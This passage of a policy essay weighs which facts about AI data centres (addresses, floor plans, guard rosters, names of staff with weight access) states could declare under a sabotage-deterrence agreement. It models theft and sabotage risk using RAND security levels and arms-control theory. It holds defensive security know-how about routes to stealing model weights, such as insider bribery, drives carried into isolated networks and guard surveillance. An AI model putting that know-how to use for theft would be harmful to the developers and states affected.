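In the Gulf strikes, AWS lost the data that customers kept only in the Bahrain region or in the worst-hit zone in the Emirates. Most customers still resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and exceeded what the region's backup arrangements could withstand, so copies in neighbouring zones were lost together. A developer with a model worth billions would presumably keep at least one copy further away.

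A list of sites therefore lets B threaten to delay a project, but not to erase a model. This weakens the case for declaring where the weights are, since B still couldn't be sure a strike would destroy the model. MAIM can work without erasure as long as B acts before the dangerous model is finished. After that, a surviving copy may be able to do a great deal on a small part of A's hardware, and it would be too late to delay the next training run.

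### Training spread over several sites

So far B's knowledge has been a fixed percentage, but in practice it depends on chance, and how much it varies depends on how many sites A uses. If A trains at a single site that B has an 80 per cent chance of knowing about, B has an 80 per cent chance of being able to stop the run completely and otherwise can do nothing. If A spreads the run evenly over ten sites, each with the same 80 per cent chance of being known, B has only an 11 per cent chance of knowing all ten and being able to stop the run completely. But it has a more than 99 per cent chance of knowing at least five, which is enough to double the length of the run.

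Ten small sites are harder for B to find than one large one. If B's chance of knowing where each one is fell to 50 per cent, it would have only a 62 per cent chance of knowing where at least five are. A could lower B's chances further by renting ordinary commercial halls, or by keeping one site off the list, which is a problem for whoever checks the declarations.

Delaney names distributed training and hardened underground sites as ways for the United States to carry on under attack, and suggests that anyone who would rather see the country race invest in distributed training. Delaney also gives the counterpoint that AI computing is still very centralised, and that changing this would take time and money while a rival catches up. Spreading a training run across sites makes it depend on the links between them, which gives saboteurs a new target. For now, a list of large sites probably covers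 most of what a rival needs to know. If the agreement is to last, it should define a declarable site by what it contributes to a shared training run. Otherwise, owners could avoid declaring their sites by building smaller ones.

### Whether a rival can see enough to act

Everything above assumes that B knows *when* to strike, the assumption critics of MAIM have attacked hardest. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. New algorithms and model designs, or more efficient use of data, may matter as much, and none of these is visible from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model it had trained cheaply.

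Arnold worries that American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud service, or they might miss a breakthrough until it was too late. A government that fears missing a breakthrough more than it fears a false alarm will lean towards attacking on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may decide to attack first.

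In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics, doubts that superintelligence will have any equivalent of the paper filters that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive dust in those filters within weeks of the secret test, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it had happened. Rehman expects that people may take some time to agree that superintelligence has arrived.

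David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI. A threat deters only if the side making it can tell when the other has crossed the line. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as that line. Abecassis objects that companies will approach it gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. By the time they have clearly crossed it, there may be little time left to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat works only if the state can already tell when its rival crosses the line.

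Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a line can be inexact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival appears eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can begin with vague lines and sharpen them through talks, or through mild sabotage that shows their displeasure.

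This answers the complaint about exact lines well, but it does less to address Arnold's false alarms. Vagueness may make A more cautious, but B's analysts must still decide whether a busy data centre is training something dangerous or serving customers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility would push states towards early or mistaken attacks. Their solution is more transparency, which still leaves the question of what exactly each side should disclose.

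### Whether delay is enough

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can deny a state its goal. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. By the formula above, a cyberattack that disabled 11 per cent of A's chips would lengthen a six-month run by about three weeks. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Abecassis admits that the sample is small.

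A physical attack could in theory cause a much longer delay, though at a far higher risk of war. If B disables 80 per cent of A's computing power and A rebuilds in 18 months, the six-month run finishes about 14 months late. Whether that is enough depends on how far ahead A is. If A leads by only months, as two critics of MAIM described the American lead over China in 2025, a 14-month delay would probably erase the lead, provided that A doesn't strike back at B's sites. If it does, both are delayed and A may stay ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept that outcome, because they want to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

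Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that the second depends partly on the third, but they suggest a limit to what disclosure could achieve. Declaring sites would mainly affect the second estimate, and even if it made effective sabotage certain, the total would rise only to 42 per cent.

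### The objections a site declaration can answer

A declaration most directly addresses Arnold's concern about scattered projects. An intelligence service with a reasonably complete list has far fewer buildings to search for and can concentrate on the ones that matter. Stating each site's purpose would also help with some false alarms. If China had declared its new halls as a cloud service, American analysts would at least have had an innocent explanation to check, although the same halls could later train a model. Because rivals share the first facts by agreement, nobody has to extract them with a threat, which eases the circularity that troubles Abecassis.

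A list of sites shows where a project is but not how far it has got. It can't reveal a better algorithm or show that automated research has begun. Nobody in 2024 could have learned from such a list what DeepSeek was about to release. The list therefore doesn't supply the paper filters that Rehman says are missing.

A crisis could even get worse if a rival knows where a run is happening but not how far along it is. Suppose A declares that Larkfield holds 60 per cent of its computing power, and B suspects that a dangerous six-month run has started there. Destroying Larkfield would delay the run by nine months if it has just begun, but by about six weeks if one month remains. B doesn't know which delay to expect, so it has a reason to strike early, before it is sure that the run is dangerous.

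The parties could reduce this pressure by basing their line on something that a declaration does show. Abecassis suggests limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a state may concentrate in data centres, both of which a rival can monitor long before a dangerous model exists. B would then watch Larkfield's size and have less need to guess what was running inside. Abecassis concedes that such limits would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The state in the lead would bear most of that loss.

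## Working out what a thief gains from each fact

A declaration that helps a military planner may be nearly useless to a thief, who has to copy the weights and get the copy out. To judge a disclosure, a drafter needs to know which methods of theft it helps and how likely a thief would be to succeed without it.

### Five classes of attacker

The usual scale for these questions comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it defines a security level at which a company could probably stop those attackers.

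| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper end of the class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider with less money but existing access |
| SL4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
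| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

According to RAND, the most capable states can mount more than a hundred operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A treaty partner would presumably use one of those on a model it thought could decide the balance of power. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

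The report also lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Twenty, in five categories, exploit software, passwords, access controls, badly protected copies or the model itself. The rest involve hard-to-reach networks and signals (three), physical access (seven), suppliers (three) and people (five). By a rough count, only eight of the 38 need somebody at or near the site. The count ignores how likely each route is to work, but a street address is irrelevant to most of them. RAND mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta and Mistral, and neither leak involved a break-in at a data centre.

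### What the levels keep secret

RAND doesn't ask a company to hide its address at any of the five levels. At SL1 and SL2, the company can store weights in the guarded data centres of ordinary cloud providers. At SL3, at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints must separate any public space from the machines, but RAND doesn't ask the company to conceal the floor plan.

A general rule of secrecy first appears at SL4. The company treats details of at least the significant parts of its "weight security system" as sensitive, stores the documents securely, and keeps staff from discussing the system outside secure places. The rule would probably cover guard arrangements and which room holds the weights. A company could reasonably extend it to the list of places where it keeps copies, but that would be hard to do for a building's address that already appears in public permits.

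Hiding addresses may still be useful even though RAND doesn't mention them, because it offers its benchmarks as a starting point, not a complete standard. At SL5, RAND also asks for protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence material and refers companies to the government's specifications for secure rooms.

### The newer standards

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a company could reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier AI companies. Under the draft, a company would cut off the network it uses to develop its most sensitive models from the outside world. Within that network, it would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each confined to one facility, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Only the most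 thoroughly vetted staff could enter unescorted, and always at least two at a time.

The buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. According to Thiergart and colleagues' summary, the rules require unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray electronic signals, and a guard response within 5 or 15 minutes of an alarm, depending on how staff store the material. They forbid windows unless safety codes require them. The summary doesn't mention signs, who may see the building plans, or concealing the location. A drafter should check the full government specifications on these points before asking for floor plans, because a company that has promised to follow the specifications may not be free to hand over its plans.

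The SL5 draft has no rule on hiding addresses or staff names either. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a rule about names could still follow. The lack of a rule about addresses is more significant, because an owner who wants a secret site has to plan for secrecy before buying the land and can't easily hide a site the public already knows about.

The draft lets a builder adopt different parts of ICD 705 depending on whether the main worry is theft of weights and encryption keys, or sabotage as well. This choice bears on any clause against hardening, because engineers evidently think a building's construction can, to some extent, protect against theft separately from sabotage. That separation isn't possible in the network, because cutting it off from the outside world keeps out both hackers who want to steal and those who want to sabotage.

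Official guidance is less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, so it omits most of what a declaration would contain. But NIST has put facility construction, physical security and personnel security on the agenda of a workshop. The law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became contract requirements, so the draft may matter more than its voluntary status suggests.

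The alert also describes a threat in the draft to data centres that train a model together. They may depend on public high-speed networks, where attackers can intercept the traffic. A declaration that named the sites in a shared run would therefore show a thief which connections to target. Strong encryption would remove much of that advantage.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, concludes that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. Outside classified settings, for example, they rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. A company can therefore comply with several respected standards and still have an exposed layout.

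### A formula for the added risk

Suppose a fact would raise a thief's chance of success from *p*0 to *p*1, and there is a chance *d* that the thief knows it anyway. Before the owner discloses it, the thief's overall chance is *d* × *p*1 + (1 − *d*) × *p*0. Afterwards it is *p*1. The difference is what the disclosure adds:

added risk = (1 − *d*)(*p*1 − *p*0)

A fact adds little if the thief probably has it already or if it would hardly help them. The table applies the formula to Larkfield, a fictional site belonging to State A. All the numbers are invented too, and only their rough order matters.

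| Fact about Larkfield | Chance the thief knows it anyway (*d*) | Gain in the chance of success (*p*1 − *p*0) | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| What the building is for | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Floor plan | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| Guard roster | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Names of staff with access to the weights | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.056 |

On these figures, declaring the address adds one successful theft in 2,000 attempts, and declaring the guard roster adds one in 25. Even large errors in the estimates would not close this gap. With *d* at 0.95, the address would have to raise the thief's chance by 80 percentage points to be as dangerous as the roster. The result is more sensitive to the assumption that everyone already knows the address. If outsiders had only an even chance of finding the site, declaring its address would add one theft in 200 attempts, ten times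 as many. A state with many unidentified sites, as China probably has, therefore takes on more risk by declaring addresses, though still much less than by declaring rosters.

The formula treats facts one at a time, which can be misleading. Suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance of success knowing neither the floor plan nor the roster, 5 per cent with the plan, 7 per cent with the roster, and 20 per cent with both. Separately, the two facts add 3 and 5 percentage points, but together they add 18. A drafter should apply the formula to all the facts together as well as to each one.

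It also describes a single attempt, and a state may try many times, as RAND points out about its own estimates of success. If the roster raises the chance of success per attempt from 2 to 7 per cent, it raises the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts from 18 to 52 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one usually puts the owner on guard.

Finally, *d* depends on the thief. A foreign intelligence service with its own satellites may know things about Larkfield that a criminal gang doesn't. A declaration that reveals little to the partner could therefore be worth much more to someone who steals it from the partner's files.

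### Addresses and what buildings are for

An address helps a thief only with the few kinds of attack that need someone on site. RAND mentions a robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which intruders overpowered a guard and took servers worth thousands of dollars. The robbers needed to know where the building was, but they were stealing hardware. Thieves after a model would also have to find the right machines and defeat the encryption on them.

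A state could use far more force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Those soldiers were acting in their own country, whereas a foreign army that seized an American or Chinese site would be starting a war, and the owner would know at once that its weights were at risk. Such an army would need to know where the site was, but it could find a large data centre without the owner declaring its location.

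A building's purpose matters somewhat more, because a thief with limited time has to choose a target. According to FAI, the checkpoints that developers save during a long training run to restart after a failure are also portable copies of the model. Declaring that Larkfield trains frontier models therefore reveals that it holds copies of them, though a thief would learn little from this about a flagship site.

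Declaring the minor sites that hold a copy of the weights would be riskier. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate theft route, and estimates that even a professional criminal group would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting one at a company with only basic security. A thief who stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs took personal data on 17.5 million people without having to approach the department's main systems. A list of every building with a copy would point a thief to the least protected one, while adding little to a striker's ability to delay training.

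### Floor plans and guards

A thief can use a floor plan to work out which doors and corridors lead to the weights and which outside walls are close to them. This helps with both physical entry and eavesdropping, since electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby listener can sometimes interpret. RAND recounts how the CIA placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine. To do this, the CIA had to know which room the machine was in. Many experts think a large model is too big to steal this way, but a thief might be able to steal an encryption key, which is short.

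Part of Larkfield's plan may already be public through permits and construction photographs, which is why its *d* in the table is 0.4. The guard roster is better hidden and more directly useful to a thief. At the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Anyone planning a similar deception would want to know who checks the cleaners and when.

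Files about guards also leak by accident. In 2017 an employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted memory stick in the street. It held details of security patrols, the positions of cameras and the plans for protecting the Queen. The airport had presumably guarded the original files with some care, but it did not control the copy. A declaration also puts a copy in a foreign government's files.

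Some thieves may get the same information remotely. Activist hackers once gained access to live and archived video from hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras. They didn't use it for burglary, but RAND notes that a thief could use such access to find blind spots. If Larkfield's cameras were that easy to hack, *d* for its guard arrangements would be well above 0.2, and the cameras would need fixing first.

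State A can make a leaked roster out of date within a week by changing Larkfield's shifts. Moving a wall takes months and may stop the machines, so a leaked floor plan may do more damage than a leaked roster, even though the table ranks the plan lower.

### The names of people with access

Names help with more kinds of theft than anything else in the table. A thief can use them to bribe or threaten someone, to write a convincing false message, or to attack an employee's devices at home. The password company LastPass lost customers' data after attackers entered through outdated software on an employee's personal computer, and facts about the company's buildings would have helped them little.

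RAND's experts estimated that a criminal syndicate bribing insiders at an average technology company with basic security would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of advancing a theft of the weights. For a top-priority state operation, they put the chance above 80 per cent. They gave extortion the same scores. They thought a syndicate was unlikely to get an agent hired by the company, but put the chance for a top-priority state operation above 80 per cent. These scores measure progress towards a theft, so they overstate the chance of completing one. They also apply to a company much less secure than a frontier developer should be.

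Documented cases show that a thief may already be an employee. Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, was sentenced to four years in prison for stealing the company's trade secrets before a flight to China. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, also took material from his employer. Neither needed a list of colleagues, which would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service that had no one inside and wanted to know whom to approach.

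States have worked hard to get such lists. Attackers based in China stole tens of millions of background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management after taking a login from a subcontractor. The records came from the SF-86, a form on which applicants for security clearances describe their lives in detail. The SL5 draft would have AI companies collect a private version of the same form from every employee. That is probably necessary to vet them, but it would create a file that a rival would value almost as highly as the weights.

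Many names are already public. Employees describe their jobs online, and the SL5 draft thanks senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic by name. Outsiders mostly lack the short list of people who can access the weights. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies. In a company of 5,000, a thief who learned those names would have at most 20 people to investigate instead of 5,000. Limiting access is good practice, but it makes each name on the list more valuable to a thief. A rival planning a strike gains nothing from the list, so there is no reason to declare it.

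### Whether secrecy is worth relying on

Many security engineers would object that a well-protected site should stay safe even if a thief knows its whole design. The rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key, which its owner can easily change, stays secret.

RAND's benchmarks largely follow the rule. From SL3 upwards, a company must assume that attackers may have spent longer studying its systems than the people who built them did. It hires an outside team to break in, and gives that team its designs, its code and employees' credentials. It also needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold if all the others fail. On this view, a company that is afraid to let a partner read a description of its defences ought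 to improve them.

Secrecy can also protect bad design. Police forces around the world use a radio encryption standard called TETRA. An export version contained a hidden weakness that cut its keys to 32 bits, which leaves about four billion possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The weakness existed from 1995, but the public learned of it only in 2023. Until then, buyers could not see how poor their protection was, while anyone who knew of the weakness could listen in.

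Yet RAND also recommends some secrecy. At SL3 a company may set up decoys, such as a false copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, and most employees shouldn't know where the decoys are. SL4 adds monitoring systems that most employees can't see. Many experts doubt that decoys work, and a decoy can work only if the thief doesn't know about it.

Buildings also differ from ciphers. Thousands of researchers can attack a published cipher without harming anyone, and their failures are evidence that it is sound, but nobody can test Larkfield's night shift that way. A burglar also risks arrest while gathering information, unlike someone attacking a cipher at home. Suppose a thief needs to watch the guards for ten weeks to learn their routine, with a 5 per cent chance of being noticed each week. The thief has about a 60 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If a leaked roster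 cuts the watching to two weeks, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. If one in six unnoticed thieves went on to succeed, the roster would raise the overall chance of theft by about 5 percentage points, the figure used in the table.

So the engineers' rule is a good guide to only some facts. State A should lose very little by saying that it encrypts its weights and requires two people for every entry. Such statements would also help State B judge whether Larkfield's protections break the clause against hardening. Rosters, names and the positions of decoys are more like keys, because they protect the site only while they are secret. Floor plans are harder to classify because they stay valid for years, as a cipher's design does, but the owner can't publish them for testing and then correct any flaws.

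### Cheaper hacking and isolated networks

Remote theft is likely to become cheaper. RAND points out that a state can reuse hacking tools it has already built, so another attack costs far less than the first. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* lists AI-powered attacks among the threats in NIST's draft. But the SL5 draft would remove the outside connection that most remote attacks need.

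A small extension of the formula shows how these changes affect the value of a fact about the building. Suppose a thief tries both a remote attack, which succeeds with probability *r*, and a physical attack, whose probability of success rises from *q*0 to *q*1 if the thief knows the fact. If the two attempts are independent, knowing the fact raises the overall probability of theft by (1 − *r*)(*q*1 − *q*0). The fact is therefore worth less to the thief when the remote attack is more likely to succeed.

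| Larkfield's network | Chance of remote theft (*r*) | Added risk from the address | Added risk from the guard roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected and poorly defended | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.016 |
| Isolated | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.038 |

These numbers are also invented, and they use the same values as before for *d* and for the gain in the physical attack. Cheaper hacking makes an address less useful to a thief, but the address was already of so little use that the change is unimportant. Isolating the network has a larger effect, because it more than doubles the danger of disclosing the roster. Larkfield is still much safer overall with an isolated network, though most of the remaining risk comes from physical entry and from its staff.

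The limits on data flow have the same effect. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting all the data that leaves the protected system each year to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to send out a full copy. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size would probably still work fairly well, but sending it out would take five years. An employee who wasn't stopped could carry either copy out on a single hard drive.

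Isolated networks aren't completely cut off. One of RAND's experts said that secret American networks of this kind had about 300 unintended contacts with the outside a year. The security firm ESET identified 17 families of malicious software, all with suspected links to states, that used portable drives to reach isolated networks over 15 years. Somebody usually had to carry the drive in. According to press accounts that RAND cites, the attackers who got Stuxnet into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz set up several front companies so that one mechanic could enter with a drive. Their aim was sabotage, but a thief could use the same kind of access.

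Rules that require two people at every entry make this harder, but they also make the roster more sensitive. Suppose Larkfield has 20 people with access to the weights, and two of them would help a thief. If A pairs staff at random, the chance that those two share a particular shift is one in 190. A thief with the roster can look up when they will be paired instead of hoping it happens. A can counter this by choosing the pairs at the last minute, so that there is no useful roster to declare or steal.

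The facts an owner can safely declare therefore change as its security improves. While hackers can steal Larkfield's weights through the network, a detailed plan of the building adds comparatively little to the danger. If A then isolates the network, B still has the plan, and A may have to rebuild part of the site to get the full benefit of its new defences.

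## Finding a level of disclosure both sides can accept

A site's address helps an attacker more than a thief, while a staff list is far more useful to the thief. Many other facts help both, so a drafter still has to decide how much a state can safely reveal in total. Arms control negotiators have faced much the same decision for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model it mathematically and argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat often also reveal how to defeat the inspected state.

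### A host and a monitor

The model has two states, here called the host and the monitor. The host might secretly arm, and the monitor wants to prevent this. They also disagree about something valuable, such as territory, which they divide between them in each period.

At the start of a period, the monitor either offers a division or takes costly action, which could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. After an offer, the host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the host accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. If the attempt to arm succeeds, it becomes public at once, because the host wants credit for its new strength. If it fails, the monitor may still detect it.

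The monitor can watch a closed host only with its own spies and satellites. If the host also admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports information, the monitor is more likely to catch it cheating. But this openness can help the monitor in a conflict, because inspectors may recruit agents, identify targets or notice weaknesses.

Without a deal, the host stays closed and arms. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the monitor expects anyway. The monitor then either puts up with the arming or acts against it. Both outcomes waste resources, so the two states could gain from a deal in which the host doesn't arm and the monitor offers it better terms.

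### The conditions for a deal

Suppose the disputed thing is worth 1 in each period and both states discount each later period by a factor *δ*, so its total value is 1/(1 − *δ*). Arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the monitor detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. Conflict is worth *M* to the monitor and *H* to the host, or *N* to the host once it has armed. If the two would fight without a deal, a deal creates a surplus *S* = 1/(1 − *δ*) − *M* − *H*.

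Proposition 2 in the article says that a deal can work with the host closed if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *H*) − *k*

The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating. The host loses the reward if its arming succeeds, or if the arming fails and the monitor notices. The right side is what the host can expect to gain by arming, minus the cost.

Proposition 3 covers a deal with the host open, which has to meet two conditions. The first is the same inequality with a higher *τ*, and with *M*′ and *H*′ in place of *M* and *H*, for a conflict that begins while the host is open. The second, slightly rearranged, is

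*M*′ + *λN* + (1 − *λ*)*H* − *k*/*δ* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

Here *M*′ is what the monitor could get by attacking an open host. The other terms on the left are what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. A deal must give each state at least what it could get by these means, so the two amounts can't add up to more than the total value.

The first condition sets the transparency requirement, which is the least openness at which the monitor would catch cheating often enough to deter it. The second sets the security requirement, which is the most openness a host can allow before the monitor gains more by exploiting that openness than by keeping the deal. A workable deal needs a level of openness between the two. If openness revealed nothing of military use, the second condition would always hold, and some level of monitoring would support a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

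### A worked example

Let *δ* be 0.9, so the total value is 10. The host gives up 0.1 to try to arm, and succeeds half the time. Conflict is worth 4 to each state, but 7.5 to the host once it has armed. The monitor detects a failed attempt through its own intelligence with probability 0.2.

Without a deal, these two states fight. If the monitor tolerated the arming, they would have 9.82 left to share after its cost, but the monitor would insist on at least 4 and the host could expect 5.95, for a total of 9.95. Conflict leaves them 8 in total, so a deal would create a surplus of 2.

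A closed deal fails because the left side of its condition, 0.9 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.08, is smaller than the right side, 0.45 × 3.5 − 0.1 = 1.475. The host would cheat unless the monitor's unaided chance of detection rose to about 0.64.

Suppose the host opens up, and each unit increase in the chance of detection shifts 0.5 of the value of conflict from the host to the monitor. Raising that chance from 0.2 to 0.85 makes conflict worth 4.325 to the monitor and 3.675 to the host. The table shows the value of the host's future under each of the host's choices, if the monitor gives the host as much as it can without preferring to attack.

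| Chance of detection | Host complies | Host stays open and cheats | Host closes, then arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.15 | 5.18 | 5.08 |
| 0.85 | 5.11 | 5.06 | 5.08 |
| 0.95 | 5.06 | 4.95 | 5.08 |

At 0.75 the host does best by cheating in secret. At 0.95 secret cheating would be foolish, but attacking is so attractive to the monitor that it can't offer the host enough to stay open. Only the middle row gives a deal that both would keep. Such deals are possible between about 0.79 and 0.92.

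The width of this band depends on how much the monitor learns that it could use in a conflict.

| Conflict value moved per unit of openness | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the deal can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | More than 1 | 0.56 |

The chance of detection needed to deter the host rises down the table. The monitor could get more by attacking, so it has less to offer the host, while successful arming is still worth 7.5. In the last row no deal exists, because even certain detection wouldn't deter the host.

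The surplus matters as much as the inspections. If each state valued conflict at 4.5 instead of 4, the surplus would halve, and no amount of monitoring would support a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks today's nuclear powers are in roughly this position, because their leaders don't expect serious consequences if they fail to agree. Their predecessors came to expect them only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

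The example follows Coe and Vaynman's model, except that the host has an even chance of success in each period, whereas they assume periods too short for much arming before the monitor reacts. The example may be more realistic for AI, where a rival with perfect detection could still learn of a breakthrough too late to stop it.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

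After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American intelligence couldn't confirm this. American intelligence had missed much of the earlier nuclear programme, and some of Iraq's weapons work came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Very intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, but the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

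Iraq's case weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a state reveals its intentions by refusing transparency, because Iraq had a different reason for refusing. A government that kept inspectors out of an AI site might simply be afraid of theft.

The naval powers limited their large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections, but battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could watch their construction. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unseen, but they mattered little.

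The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military aircraft, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Inspection was feasible, since the Allies had already supervised Germany's disarmament, but Britain refused it. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had exposed the shortage, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Governments may likewise resist inspection of AI sites because the sites are less secure than the governments have claimed.

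In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers. The Americans asked for inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately didn't want inspections either. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the SALT I agreement limited launchers without inspectors. It covered launchers rather than missiles because satellites couldn't reliably see the missiles.

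*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this success differently. In the early 1960s, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The two became easier to tell apart mainly because the missiles moved into hardened silos, not because satellites improved. Both explanations may be partly right, and they have similar implications for anyone drafting an agreement. An agreement is easier to check if it limits something visible from outside, such as the size of a data centre, even if the other side worries more about what happens inside.

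The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could be hidden from satellites. American negotiators first asked for inspections at any time and place. They then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American radar and stealth technology, and the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

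The solution was much narrower. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two shared the same first stage. American inspectors at the factory gate used an X-ray device to measure the second stage through the closed canister, without revealing how the permitted missile worked. Both sides knew this would miss some violations. The trade-off became milder partly because of this new device and partly because Soviet political leaders came to value their secrets less, having decided that their generals mostly feared embarrassment.

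These cases are good evidence that fear of exposure has blocked agreements, but weaker evidence that the model can predict future cases, because Coe and Vaynman already knew how the negotiations had ended when they used the records to judge how severe each trade-off was. Few internal Soviet records are available, too.

### Secrets that share a building

Coe and Vaynman call a secret "colocated" with a limited item if monitoring the item might expose the secret too. Saddam's security arrangements were colocated with the places where he might have hidden weapons. They use this idea to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out the military bases suspected of explosives testing. Inspectors at those bases could have collected targeting information.

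Vaynman and Volpe argue that the risk depends on how widely a technology is used. Nuclear plants are usually separate from other military work, so their inspectors learn little about anything else, and many states have accepted intrusive visits. AI has uses almost everywhere, and its military versions look much like its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe put technologies like this in a "dead zone", where limits require inspections so close that they reveal too much. A paper from NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, similarly calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap.

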